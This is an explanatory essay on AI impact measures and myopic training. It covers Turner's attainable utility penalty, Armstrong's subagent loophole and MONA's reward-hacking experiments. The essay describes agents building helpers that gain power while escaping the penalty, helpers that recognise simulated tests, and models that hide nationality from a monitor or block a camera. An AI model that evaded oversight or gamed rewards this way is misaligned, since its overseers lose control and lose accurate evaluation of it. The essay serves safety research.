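Turner proposed choosing λ by starting with a large value and lowering it slowly until the agent did something reasonably helpful. He argued that this avoids catastrophe as long as the formula penalizes catastrophic plans much more than the most impactful plan the designers would accept, for instance ten times more. A penalty that counts steps does not guarantee this, because a three-step catastrophe gets a smaller penalty than a ten-step errand.

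Discounted to the start, the penalties for the ten-step walk total about 9.7λ and the ordinary prize is worth 90.4, so the agent sets out if λ is below about 9.4. For the prize worth a million, it sets out if λ is below about 94,000.

Suppose one agent can get both a large reward for controlling an industry, which is ten steps away, and a small reward for doing the task its designers want done.

If the errand lies in the opposite direction, equation 5 works as Turner hoped. Each step towards the errand takes the agent away from the big prize and lowers what it could attain, so the step incurs no penalty. With λ at 100,000, the agent does the errand and leaves the industry alone, so the designers can stop lowering λ there.

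If the errand takes five steps that are also the first five steps of the best plan for controlling the industry, each step incurs the full penalty of λ/γ. The errand alone would justify these penalties only if λ were below about 19, but the agent already starts working toward control of the industry once λ falls to 94,000. Designers who gradually lowered λ would therefore see no helpful behavior before the catastrophic plan. Many useful jobs probably begin this way, because modest and ambitious projects often share first steps, such as getting access to accounts or collecting materials.

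### Krakovna's and Shah's objections

Krakovna didn't think the revised formula should become the standard definition of AUP. She argued that measuring power with the task reward sets the reward and the penalty directly against each other, so the agent will probably either do nothing or simply pursue its reward, depending on λ. She is right when a single road leads to a single prize, where the agent walks straight to the prize if λ is below 9.4 and never moves if λ is above it. The errand in the opposite direction is an exception, but it depends on the layout of the world.

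She also objected that the formula can't prevent side effects even in principle. A penalty based on random goals penalizes breaking a vase. One based on the agent's own task could do so only if the task needs the vase, and even then equation 5 wouldn't, because it doesn't penalize losses. Her example is an AI system rewarded for designing new viruses in a laboratory. If a virus escapes and causes a pandemic, the system is no better at designing viruses than before, so it isn't penalized, though it would be penalized for reading biology textbooks.

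Turner agreed that the formula would do badly on side effects, but said he had built it for another problem. He was relying on a conjecture that when an agent with a badly chosen goal causes a catastrophe, it does so because it seeks power. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent agent would avoid breaking vases for as long as people had power over it, since breaking them would get it into trouble. Krakovna wasn't convinced. A capable system could cause a pandemic or an accidental nuclear war without trying to gain power.

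Krakovna had also said nobody had validated the new version experimentally. Turner answered that it would be fairer to say nobody had done so thoroughly. She replied that, as far as she could tell, the off-switch level was the only test. She proposed a test environment where the agent could put a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world, do it while taking over, or do nothing. A good formula should produce the first behavior, and not just switch between the other two as λ changes. Turner thought a related gridworld would make a good project for a newcomer to the field.

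Shah objected that dropping the auxiliary goals gives up most of what made AUP attractive. Although he criticized those goals, he thought they were quite a good proxy for power, failing only in odd circumstances or when an agent is actively looking for gaps. Without them, he wrote, the agent is told to optimize for the task but not for the task in the long term. He saw this as similar in spirit to *satisficing*, where an agent settles for a good enough result, and *quantilization*, where it picks at random from the best few percent of its options. He preferred either of those because they are simpler.

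Turner had summed up his aim as optimizing an objective without becoming more able to optimize it, and Shah said he didn't know what that meant. Turner gave the example of a factory manager who is told to make a lot of paperclips this month but will lose his job if he increases production capacity or upgrades the machines. The manager can still plan ahead and prevent problems. Shah thought the example made sense only because Turner had listed what was forbidden. He asked whether the manager may repair a broken machine, buy a second factory, make the staff work longer hours, or switch to steel that produces fewer defects. He also asked what it would mean to optimize for curing cancer without becoming more able to cure it. Turner called these good questions but still felt the idea had some merit.

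Equation 5 doesn't resolve Shah's questions about the factory either. The penalty is λ/γ whether the manager's best move today is to repair the machine or to buy the second factory.

### An agent that hardly plans ahead

In 2021 a reader asked Turner how an agent under equations 3 to 5 could do anything superhuman. The agent is rewarded for what it achieves on the next step and penalized for improving its position for later steps, but few real tasks can be finished in one step. An agent that makes paperclips has to start by moving its arm towards the wire. It would earn no reward for that and be penalized for improving its prospects, so the reader expected it to stay still.

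The reader argued that if the designers also rewarded the arm movement, they would have to recognize each useful step in advance, and the agent would end up doing whatever a person thought best at each moment. If the agent devised a new kind of paperclip machine that took many steps to build, nobody would know to reward the early steps.

Turner's first answer was that the agent still maximizes the discounted sum of its rewards, so it can take an unrewarded step to reach a later reward. This is correct, but the penalty limits how far ahead it is worth planning. With the 2019 settings of λ = 0.67 and γ = 0.996, the penalty is about 0.67 for each penalized step. For a reward of 1, the agent would take one penalized step before the step that collects the reward, but not two. A larger reward can justify more penalized steps.

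Turner then accepted much of the objection. He wrote that Equation 5 penalizes the agent for moving towards its objective, and that this was weird and one reason he wasn't satisfied with the equation. He had wanted an agent that works with the resources it has and is penalized heavily for acquiring more. He compared this agent to a hiker who starts at 1,050 feet and may walk anywhere between 1,000 and 1,400 feet. By then he thought it was worse to penalize an agent's gains on its own goal than its average gain over many goals, and he doubted that any simple formula would capture what he meant.

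## A helper machine built over several turns

Equation 5 penalizes the agent for every step towards its goal, so the agent has a reason to have something else take those steps. It could build a *subagent*, a separate machine or program that works towards the agent's goal, and then stop acting. A stepwise penalty compares the agent's latest action with a no-op, so an agent that performs the no-op receives no penalty, whatever the rest of the world is doing. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, pointed this out in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* (2020). The agent can therefore be penalized only while it builds the subagent.

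Turner had expected the penalty to be large enough to deter an agent from building a helper. In 2018 he wrote that creating a high-impact successor is about as impactful as being that successor. However, a commenter called Ofer, and then Armstrong, found a way for an agent to build one without incurring the penalty.

### Five turns of building

The ten-step walk is the easiest case. The agent can walk to the goal square itself, or it can spend five turns building a robot that walks at the same speed. The agent receives a reward of 100 when either of them reaches the square, and γ is 0.99.

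While the agent builds, its best plan is still to drop its tools and walk. That plan is worth 90.4, the same as if it had paused instead, so Equation 5 gives a penalty of zero on each of the five turns. The agent then sits still while the robot walks. The agent's attainable utility rises from 90.4 to 100, but the agent incurs no penalty because the rise would happen anyway.

The robot reaches the prize five turns later than the agent would by walking, so building it is worth 86.0 at the start. Walking is worth 90.4 minus penalties of about 9.7λ, so a stronger penalty makes building the robot more attractive, and the agent prefers it whenever λ is above about 0.46.

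A robot that can do more than its builder is harder to build without a penalty. Suppose a ditch surrounds the prize and only the robot can cross it. Each turn of building then brings the prize one turn nearer than a pause would, and Equation 5 penalizes it by λ/γ, or about 5.05λ over the five turns. Ofer and Armstrong's counterexample removes these penalties by changing the robot's schedule.

The agent starts by writing the robot's program, which includes a delay. If the agent finishes the robot on time, at the end of turn 5, the robot keeps itself and the agent still for one turn, then starts work. If the agent finishes one turn late, the robot starts work at once.

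| Turn | What the agent does | Robot starts work | Robot starts work if the agent pauses on this turn instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes the program | Turn 7 | Turn 7 |
| 2 to 4 | Assembles the robot | Turn 7 | Turn 7 |
| 5 | Finishes it and switches it on | Turn 7 | Turn 7 |
| 6 | Nothing, while the robot holds still | Turn 7 | Turn 7 |
| 7 onwards | Nothing, while the robot works | Already working | Already working |

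If the agent paused on turn 1, it could write a program without the delay on turn 2, and that robot would also start on turn 7. From turn 2 on, the delay offsets the advantage of working over pausing. The robot also has to immobilize the agent, since an agent that could use the spare turn would gain power by finishing on time. The agent has to make the program hard to change as well, because the option to delete the delay later would also let it gain power by finishing on time.

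Acting and pausing therefore leave the agent equally well off at every turn, so its penalty under equations 2 and 3 is zero. The delay lowers the plan's value at the start from 86.0 to 85.1. Five pauses in a row would have delayed the agent by four turns, but the formula only compares a single action with a single pause.

Equations 4 and 5 handle this schedule a little better than Turner's discussion suggests. They divide by what the agent loses by waiting one turn, which is also zero from turn 2 to turn 5. Under Turner's rule, the agent does nothing when the denominator is zero. Taken literally, this makes the agent pause on turn 2, which uses up its slack, and each of the four remaining building turns then incurs a penalty of λ/γ. The rule doesn't apply to the robot that is no better than its builder, because the agent would still lose by waiting when it could walk.

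A one-turn rollout would also detect the schedule. If the agent builds on turn 2 and idles on turn 3, it finishes on turn 6 and the robot starts on turn 7. If it idles on both turns, the robot starts on turn 8. The program compensates for one idle turn but not two, so an agent facing rollouts needs a different method to avoid the penalty.

### The teleporter

Armstrong's own examples use an auxiliary goal instead of the agent's task. *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* (2020) describes a robot in a long corridor that earns its task reward for reaching a blue button. Alcoves along the corridor hold teleporters, and entering one lets the robot go anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful. The auxiliary goal is to stand on a red button that only a teleporting robot can reach.

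The robot starts two moves from a teleporter. Moving closer would let it reach the red button sooner, and moving away would delay it, so the penalty applies to both moves. With a strong enough penalty, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest teleporter. So far, the penalty works as intended.

Then Armstrong puts materials for a second robot beside the first. Building it doesn't change the builder's distance from a teleporter, so the builder incurs no penalty. The second robot goes straight to a teleporter, gains the power that the penalty was supposed to prevent, and jumps to the blue button, while the builder does nothing more. Armstrong calculates that the plan is worthwhile as long as walking to the button takes at least three turns longer than building the second robot.

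His later post *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) deals with the possibility that the new robot might get in its builder's way and so change how quickly the builder could reach the red button. The builder programs the robot to do nothing for its first two turns and whatever it likes afterwards. An agent that really wanted the red button would leave at once, before the robot could interfere. The actual agent stays where it is, and after two turns the robot can act freely.

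A reader asked how the agent came to be able to build a helper, since the reader understood AUP to stop agents from gaining power, not from using power they already have. Armstrong answered that an agent always has enormous potential power, meaning all the power it could accumulate with its best strategy. In his view, the penalty is supposed to stop the agent from turning potential power into actual power, but the helper lets it do so. Shah's objection about perfect foresight depends on the same difference between the power an agent could get and the power it has.

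### A helper that recognizes the test

Rollouts should catch the teleporting robot, because it makes its journey while the builder idles, but Armstrong thinks a clever builder can often get around them. A rollout assumes that the agent first follows some fixed policy, usually repeated no-ops, and then pursues the auxiliary goal. The real agent will never pursue that goal and may never follow the fixed policy, so the penalty depends on how the helper would behave in situations that don't arise.

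The builder can program the helper for those situations. While the builder follows the rollout policy, the helper keeps the builder's ability to pursue the auxiliary goal unchanged. As soon as the builder does anything else, the helper drops this restriction. In the simulations, the builder follows the policy, so this ability stays the same and the penalty for creating the helper is zero. In reality, the builder idles. If the rollout policy is to follow the road, idling departs from it at the first bend, and the helper can then detect that it is not in a simulation.

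When the rollout policy is to do nothing, the trick fails because the builder's real and simulated behavior are the same. Armstrong's first attempt had the builder signal the difference with a harmless movement, such as spinning on the spot. A commenter called Gurkenglas apparently found the flaw. On the turn when the builder spins, the designers compare spinning and then doing nothing with doing nothing throughout. The helper runs free in the first simulation but not in the second, so the builder is penalized for spinning. Armstrong corrected the post to say that under no-op rollouts the helper is never completely free.

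This counts against replacing the no-op with a better default. A road-following rollout removes the penalty for steering, but combined with a no-op baseline, it also lets a helper recognize the test. In the discussion, Armstrong advised using the same policy for the baseline and the rollout. Idling then no longer guarantees a zero penalty. The agent would have to follow the road forever to avoid the penalty, and its helper could no longer recognize the test.

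In *(In)action rollouts*, Armstrong also tries the stricter penalty, which takes the difference at each simulated moment before averaging. The ordinary version only requires the helper to keep one weighted total the same for each auxiliary goal, so it can let the builder's prospects fall at first and compensate later. The stricter version requires the prospects to match at every moment. If the helper doesn't know which goal the simulated builder will turn to after waiting, it has to stay ready for all of them.

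He still considers this weaker than the inaction baseline. In the stricter comparison, every state except the present one is hypothetical, because the designers simulate the rollout policy to reach it. The helper can ignore these hypothetical states once it sees that the builder isn't following that policy. With the inaction baseline, the designers compare the real present state with the baseline at every step, so the helper's actions count whether or not it recognizes what the builder is doing.

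Krakovna doubted that such a helper could hold the builder's prospects at the baseline value for every goal and every rollout length unless it did nothing. Armstrong replied that the helper needs to do this only in the hypothetical case, and that the difficulty depends on how early it can tell which case it is in.

### Does the helper trip an auxiliary goal?

Krakovna's main reply to Armstrong was about the choice of auxiliary goals. She thought a stepwise baseline without rollouts wasn't worth discussing, since it misses all delayed effects with or without subagents. With rollouts, she argued, the builder avoids the penalty in Armstrong's example because the auxiliary goal rewards only the builder's own presence on the red button and the helper never goes there. If any robot's presence counted and the helper did go there, the rollout would include the helper reaching the button, and the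 builder would be penalized when it created the helper.

An agent can therefore avoid the penalty only by building helpers that achieve none of the auxiliary goals. Krakovna suggested that designers could rule out such helpers with an auxiliary goal that rewards every state except the one before the helper existed. The simulated world stays in that state without a helper, so there is no reward until a helper does something that changes it.

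Armstrong answered that this requires identifying what a subagent is, which he called an unsolved problem and suspected was unsolvable. Krakovna pointed out that her goal doesn't require solving that problem, because the designers only have to recognize the starting state. She seems to be right.

His other answer is stronger. Penalizing the agent for building a helper is enough only if that penalty is larger than the one for doing the job itself. Designers want a useful agent, so they will set the penalty low enough for it to do something. A helper has very fine control over the auxiliary goals, so creating it may incur a smaller penalty than almost any other useful action. Under Krakovna's own goal, an agent that moves one square and stops is penalized as much as one that builds a helper, because both have left the starting state for good.

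They agreed on what remains of the loophole. With no-op rollouts, an agent that builds a helper and then idles has in effect switched to the inaction baseline from the moment of creation. It is penalized once for whatever the helper will do, compared with a world in which it did nothing. Krakovna noted that the switch can benefit the agent because of the winding road problem. An agent that could install a robot driver in one turn would receive a single penalty of at most 100 and then do nothing, instead of being penalized 2,700 in total for a hundred bends. She saw this as a fault in the rollouts that needs fixing whether or not an agent builds helpers.

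### Under the inaction baseline

How much protection the switch preserves depends on how the inaction baseline affects a helper. Armstrong worked this out in a world where the agent starts eight moves from a red button. With γ = 0.99, its attainable utility for reaching the button is 0.99⁸, or 0.923, and it is penalized whenever it comes closer than eight moves. The short corridor to its task passes close to the button, so with a strong penalty the agent takes a winding corridor that needs 28 turns.

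A helper can take the short corridor in 9 turns. When the helper is next to the red button, the builder is still eight moves away, so the builder's measured power remains 0.923 and the builder incurs no penalty. The plan is worthwhile if building the helper takes fewer than 19 turns.

This works only if the builder gives up control of the helper. If the helper obeyed a shout of "go south", the builder could have the red button pressed in one turn, and its measured power would jump to 0.99. The designers could count the helper's power as well, but then they would have to say what the helper could have done. Armstrong replaces the helper with a boulder rolling past the button. It makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn, and he sees no clear difference between a machine whose programming prevents it from turning and a boulder whose momentum does.

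The builder is still penalised if the helper is going to roll onto the red button itself. Waiting is then the builder's best way to get the button pressed, so its attainable utility rises towards 1. In effect, a rule against becoming able to press the button becomes a rule against pressing it. Armstrong compares this result with *twenty billion questions*, his earlier measure, which tracks changes in a very large number of facts about the world. In the corridor of teleporters, the helper still may not press the red button, but it may learn to teleport.

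Penalties on losses of power are harder to avoid. If the builder is 15 moves from the button and has to give the helper its only pair of legs, the builder's measured power falls from 0.86 to 0, and it is penalized for the whole drop. Armstrong wrote that he was surprised this half of AUP survived. But he also described a helper that avoids both penalties by carrying its builder in a box and promising to obey orders that the builder will never give.

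These examples come from toy worlds that Armstrong designed to make his point, and nobody trained an agent to find the plans. He takes them as evidence that a more capable agent could find such plans elsewhere, since it would have many more actions to choose from. There would also be far more constraints, especially with many auxiliary goals, but the helper doesn't have to meet them all because it only has to incur a smaller penalty than the alternatives.

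### Restricting one's own future

Turner accepted that the problem was real. An early reply to Armstrong, apparently Turner's, called it the main open challenge in impact measurement. He had hoped that measuring power by the agent's own task would help. A helper that kept measured power flat would then have to hold back the task, so the agent would have no reason to build it. In the five-turn schedule, the task is held back for only one turn, so the agent still has a reason to build the helper.

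He thought the remaining fault was a design flaw in how the formula measures inaction. He wrote that people had often declared AUP doomed by problems that turned out to be fixable, so he would be surprised if this one was fatal. He granted that it had survived all his other improvements, which was some evidence that it was harder to fix. The past repairs are weak evidence that this problem can be fixed, because each of them kept the one-step comparison with inaction, which the helper exploits.

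Armstrong thinks the problem is more fundamental than the choice of no-op. The penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can lower it by restricting its own future actions. Using a helper is one way to do this, but he also gives an example without one. In the world with the red button, the agent can first make itself unable to turn while walking, then go down the short corridor past the button. Its ability to reach the button never increases, because it can no longer turn towards it. He compares this to Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the sirens.

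An office assistant could do the same with a bank account. It might arrange for the bank to refuse every payment except those already in its plan, and then take control of the account. It could then carry out its plan but do little for any other goal, so a power measure based on auxiliary goals would barely increase. Designers want some of this restriction, since an agent that can make only ten listed payments is safer than one that can make any payment, but the danger here is that the agent wrote the list itself.

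A penalty on losses discourages the agent from restricting itself, because it loses options when it does. It can avoid the penalty if it gains new options at the same moment, or if it keeps options that the measure counts but that it will never use. Turner basically agreed with Armstrong's general statement. He wondered whether some design would give the agent no incentive to restrict itself, but he didn't propose one.

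Later work has tried to rely less on the power measure. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi combines an extension of AUP with separate terms for deferring to people, preserving their access to the off-switch, telling the truth and doing the task. He weights the terms in strict order of priority and proves guarantees for multi-step settings where the agent sees only part of the world. An agent that got around the power measure would still be subject to the terms for deference and the off-switch. But if its helper gathered resources and left the off-switch alone, it would still be mainly up to the low-impact term to prevent this, and Armstrong's question about self-restriction would apply again.

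## Training an agent one step at a time: MONA (2025)

The methods described so far penalize an agent for gaining power but don't limit how far ahead it plans. Designers could instead remove the agent's reason to plan power gains over many steps, without penalizing power itself. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method of this kind, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The team worked at Google DeepMind, and its senior author, Rohin Shah, had criticized Turner's formulas.

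They aimed to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want if they understood it. A chatbot that tells users what they want to hear does this in a single step. In *multi-step* reward hacking, the agent needs at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone, such as disabling a sensor and then exploiting the blind spot. Farquhar and colleagues consider multi-step hacks more dangerous because early steps can weaken the evaluation of later ones, and because a long sequence can take the agent into situations that people don't know how to judge.

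### The two learning targets

Training makes an action more likely the more credit it receives. The two methods differ in what counts towards the credit for an action aᵢ in state sᵢ:

| Method | What the agent learns to maximize at step i |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + … to the end of the episode |
| MONA | r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + A(sᵢ, aᵢ) |

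Here r is the immediate reward and A is the *approval*, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's later prospects. The overseer can be a person or another model. The MONA row includes no later rewards. The researchers let the agent act for a whole episode, split the record into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and apply the usual training update to each step separately.

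Suppose an odd-looking action earns no reward now but sets up a trick worth 10 three steps later. With γ = 0.99, ordinary reinforcement learning credits the action with 9.7. Under MONA, its credit is just the overseer's approval. If the overseer gives it 0.2 and a normal-looking alternative 0.5, training favors the alternative. The overseer only has to find the action less promising, not recognize the trick.

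Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control any state or reward after the current step, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them. The MONA agent does have an incentive to control the approval it receives, for example by misleading the overseer about where an action will lead.

Under MONA, the overseer's approval rewards nearly the same thing that Turner's Equation 5 penalizes, an improvement in what the agent could attain for its task, but the overseer judges whether an action brings that improvement. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA would produce an optimal agent if the approval equaled the true optimal value of the next state. That agent would learn every hack that the reward function rewards. MONA protects against such hacks by replacing the true future reward with the overseer's judgment of the action.

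### Three environments and what the agents learned

In each environment, the researchers gave both methods the same rewards, so the methods differed only in whether they credited actions for rewards from later steps.

In the first, *Test-driven Development*, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a small programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code's score was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 per character. The test score had a tenth of the weight of the code score. The researchers told the model to be a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and trained each method ten times.

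Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the agent to write correct but trivial tests. After about 500 training steps, it would answer a sorting problem by repeating one test ten times, with an already sorted list, and then writing code that returned the list unchanged. Leaving out the sorting saved eight characters, or 0.016 of reward. This agent scored well on its own tests and badly on hidden ones. The MONA agent sorted the list, and it scored lower on its own tests but higher on the hidden ones. The researchers plotted these scores as learning curves and did not tabulate them.

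In *Loan Applications*, the same model summarized an invented loan application and then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. A monitor penalized summaries that mentioned the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so the highest possible average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

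The ordinary agent scored close to 1, although the monitor almost never penalized it. It had learned to convey nationality through the wording of its summaries without mentioning it. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, its score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still concealed it, so the concealment here didn't depend on the penalty. The researchers think the model was reluctant to mention nationality even before this training.

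The third environment, *Camera Dropbox*, is a 4 × 4 gridworld with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step, for at most 50 steps. The designers want one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in both.

Here the researchers could vary how many steps ahead the agent planned. They took the approval from the value function of an agent that behaved as intended. The agent learned to block the camera with longer horizons, but not with a horizon of one step, which is MONA. With noise added to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. MONA also removed the behavior from an agent that always blocked the camera at the start of training, which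 shows that it did more than keep the agent from discovering the trick.

Farquhar and colleagues also report an auction environment that didn't work. They expected ordinary training to teach two competing bidders to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating but went back to ordinary bidding, as they did under MONA, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

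### The cost in performance

MONA agents earn less measurable reward because they don't maximize its total. In the loan environment they earned about 0.4 instead of about 1, which the designers wanted. But when the reward is right, not maximizing the total loses something valuable. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought the move was a mistake, so an overseer would probably not have approved it.

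An agent can still outdo its overseer, since people can often recognize a good plan that they wouldn't have thought of. The researchers prove that if the approval comes from an expert's value function, the resulting agent earns at least as much as the expert, but how much more is unknown. In an AXRP interview with David Lindner, one of the method's designers, Filan (2025) suggested training a Go program on a good amateur's approval to see how far it would surpass the amateur. Lindner liked the idea and said his team had hoped to produce more realistic demonstrations than it did. In 2025 the team didn't recommend MONA for the systems of that time, whose reward hacks people could still detect and fix.

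### Approval that looks at outcomes

A designer might base approval on evidence from simulating what happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan environment. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model and used the quality of its decision as the approval. The agent learned to influence the frozen copy through its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again.

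An inaction rollout also simulates later events, but it produces a penalty, while a simulated outcome under MONA produces a reward, which the agent can learn to obtain by any route the simulation allows. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require approval to depend on whether an action seems good to the overseer, not on what it leads to. They rank the ways to set approval by safety. In the safest, the overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves after the agent's action. In the second safest, the overseer estimates how useful the action is if the agent continues the task. Farquhar and colleagues consider this less restrictive and expect it will often be the right choice. Prediction markets and simulations are riskier, and basing approval on the actual outcome turns MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

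Approval from a trained model would be cheaper than approval from people. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried using a trained model for approval in the gridworld, with two simple classifiers, one estimating the chance of intended behavior and the other the chance of hacking. The approval was the difference between the two estimates.

| Training method | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Behaved as intended |
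|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows provide only limited confirmation of the original result, because Heath took them from data the DeepMind team had released instead of retraining the agents. The last row comes from a small pilot with 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so the zero in that row is weak evidence of safety.

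### Small steps that each win approval

These experiments measured multi-step reward hacking, not power, so the case that MONA limits gains in power is theoretical. In *MONA*, a forum post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah write that rewarding outcomes over long periods strengthens an agent's incentive to pursue *convergent instrumental subgoals*, which are subgoals that help with almost any goal, such as acquiring resources. If an agent gets no credit from later steps, its training gives it no reason to gather resources for later use.

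Camera Dropbox shows how MONA differs from a power penalty. Optimal play from the start earns nearly 2, because the agent can always go and block the camera. If the agent could also wait, each step towards blocking the camera would raise its attainable utility for the task by only 0.01 compared with waiting, so Turner's 2019 penalty with the task as its auxiliary goal would barely penalize the plan. The penalty could be far larger for the intended push, which ends the episode and gives up the second box. MONA prevents the hack without measuring attainable utility.

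But MONA doesn't discourage power that the agent gets by other routes. Suppose the office assistant asks for a new permission every month, and the overseer gives each request an approval of 0.3, because it would help with the work, and gives 0.2 to carrying on without it. Training favors the request every time, so after twelve months the assistant has all twelve permissions without ever having planned to collect them. The 2019 penalty would at least have lowered the reward for each request, whereas MONA rewards each one.

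An overseer who remembers the earlier requests could give the twelfth a lower score. The method allows this because, as one of the researchers noted in the forum post's discussion, the overseer sees the history of the agent's actions. But the method doesn't require it, and an overseer who judges each request by the difference it makes will approve them all. The researchers acknowledge a similar problem with reward hacking, since each step toward a hack that nobody can undo may also look best to people.

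MONA (2025) does not prove that a shorter horizon is always safer. In one of its examples, an agent that looks one step ahead ends with a total reward of 91, and one that looks two steps ahead ends with −91. An agent could also take the first step of a long plan because that step pays off by itself. According to the paper, this is much less dangerous than an agent searching for such plans. That seems right for elaborate tricks, but it is less reassuring for power, because resources and permissions help with the present task as well as later ones.

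Lindner told Filan that designers should choose the longest step in which the agent couldn't cause a catastrophe or set up something irreversible. If a step is a day's work, an agent can plan a gain in power within it, and MONA gives no protection against that. Shorter steps are easier to judge, but more of them fit into a year, and the overseer has to notice a smaller change in each.

### Effects that the overseer doesn't foresee

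MONA relies on the overseer's foresight to catch delayed effects, whereas an impact penalty relies on a rollout. Suppose the agent can sign a contract that puts it in a powerful position fifty steps later. If the overseer foresees this and objects, the agent gets low approval for signing. If the overseer doesn't foresee it and the contract has no other use, the agent has no reason to learn to sign. An impact penalty without a rollout would do worse here, since an agent seeking the position could sign with almost no penalty. But if the contract also supplies parts for the current task, an overseer who misses the later effect approves it for the parts, and the agent gets the position as well. A long enough rollout would have detected the position even if nobody had thought of it.

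Filan pressed Lindner on the intermediate case, where the overseer foresees a good result but not how the agent will achieve it. He cited a 2020 argument by Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, about an AI writing a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph, imagines a finished book that sells well, and approves, without realizing that the book will be propaganda. Training then rewards the agent for starting a long plan that the overseer would have rejected. Lindner agreed this could happen but thought it unlikely, because an overseer who can predict the result will usually also see what is wrong with the method. Filan thought it might depend on how easily an agent could stumble on such actions.

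His most troubling example was an agent that sets up another optimizer, such as a program or a company, and gives it a goal that the overseer likes. The overseer can't follow how the optimizer will reach its goal but predicts that it will, and so approves. This resembles Armstrong's helper, except that Armstrong's builder had to arrange its helper carefully to avoid a penalty, while this agent only needs the overseer to like the helper's goal. Filan suggested forbidding overseers to approve the building of optimizers, then doubted that they would recognize one, since even talking with a friend could count. Lindner answered that approving an optimizer for its goal makes the approval depend on the outcome again, and that his team had no general way to avoid this.

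## Per-step constraints that carry a running total

The office assistant collected twelve permissions because the overseer scored each request without counting the earlier ones. A rule that checks one step at a time can still limit the total if something tracks how much the agent has used so far. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning, who try to keep agents from causing accidents while they learn and work, have developed many such rules. The costs these rules limit are usually collisions or visits to dangerous places. None of the papers below uses power as the cost, so the power examples are new applications of their methods.

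### A budget for the whole run

The usual framework is the *constrained Markov decision process*, which Eitan Altman set out in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). Each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the designers set a budget d₀ for the whole run. The agent solves:

maximize the expected sum of rewards, while the expected sum of costs ≤ d₀

Turner and colleagues knew of this framework but didn't want to assume that designers could list every constraint that matters. Using gains in power as the cost would replace the list with one general constraint.

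A per-step penalty is one part of the standard solution, the Lagrangian method. The agent maximizes its reward minus λ times its cost, and an outer procedure adjusts λ until the expected total cost fits the budget. In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) cite Altman's proof that a suitable λ exists if some policy stays strictly inside the budget. They also note that the agent may exceed the budget during the search for λ.

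Even with the right λ, the budget limits only the average total per run. In the ten-step walk with γ = 0.99, reaching the prize raises the agent's attainable utility by 9.6. An agent with a budget of 5 could choose at random before each run, walking to the prize 52% of the time and otherwise staying put. Its expected total would be 5, but it would use almost twice its budget whenever it walked.

### Turning the budget into a check at each state

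Chow and colleagues tested their method on a grid of 25 × 25 squares. A robot has to reach a destination within 200 steps, and 5% of its moves go to a random neighboring square. Each move has a fuel cost of 1, and arriving earns 1,000. The robot can drive over obstacles, which cover 30% of the ground in the standard setting, but each step on one incurs a safety cost of 1, against a budget of 5.

The simplest per-step rule gives every step an equal share of the budget, here 5/200, or 0.025. This keeps the total within 5, but a deliberate move onto an obstacle has an expected cost of at least 0.95, 38 times the share, so the robot could never choose to cross an obstacle, although its budget allows five crossings.

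Chow and colleagues use a *Lyapunov function* instead, an idea from control theory, where such functions track the energy that a system loses over time. Here the function L gives every state an allowance for the rest of the run. To build it, the designers need a baseline policy that already stays within the budget, such as the most cautious policy available. L has to meet three conditions:

- At the starting state, L is at most d₀.
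- At the end of the run, L is 0, and it is never negative before that.
- In every state, L covers the cost of that state plus the expected L of the next state, if the agent follows the baseline policy.

The agent may then depart from the baseline. In state x, with cost d(x), it may choose any action whose next state x′ satisfies:

d(x) + expected L(x′) ≤ L(x)

Applying this check at every state bounds the expected total cost. The starting allowance is at least the first cost plus the expected allowance at the second state. That expected allowance is at least the expected second cost plus the expected allowance at the third state, and so on until the allowance is 0. The expected total cost is therefore at most the starting value of L, which is at most d₀. The agent doesn't need a counter, because the allowance depends only on its current state.

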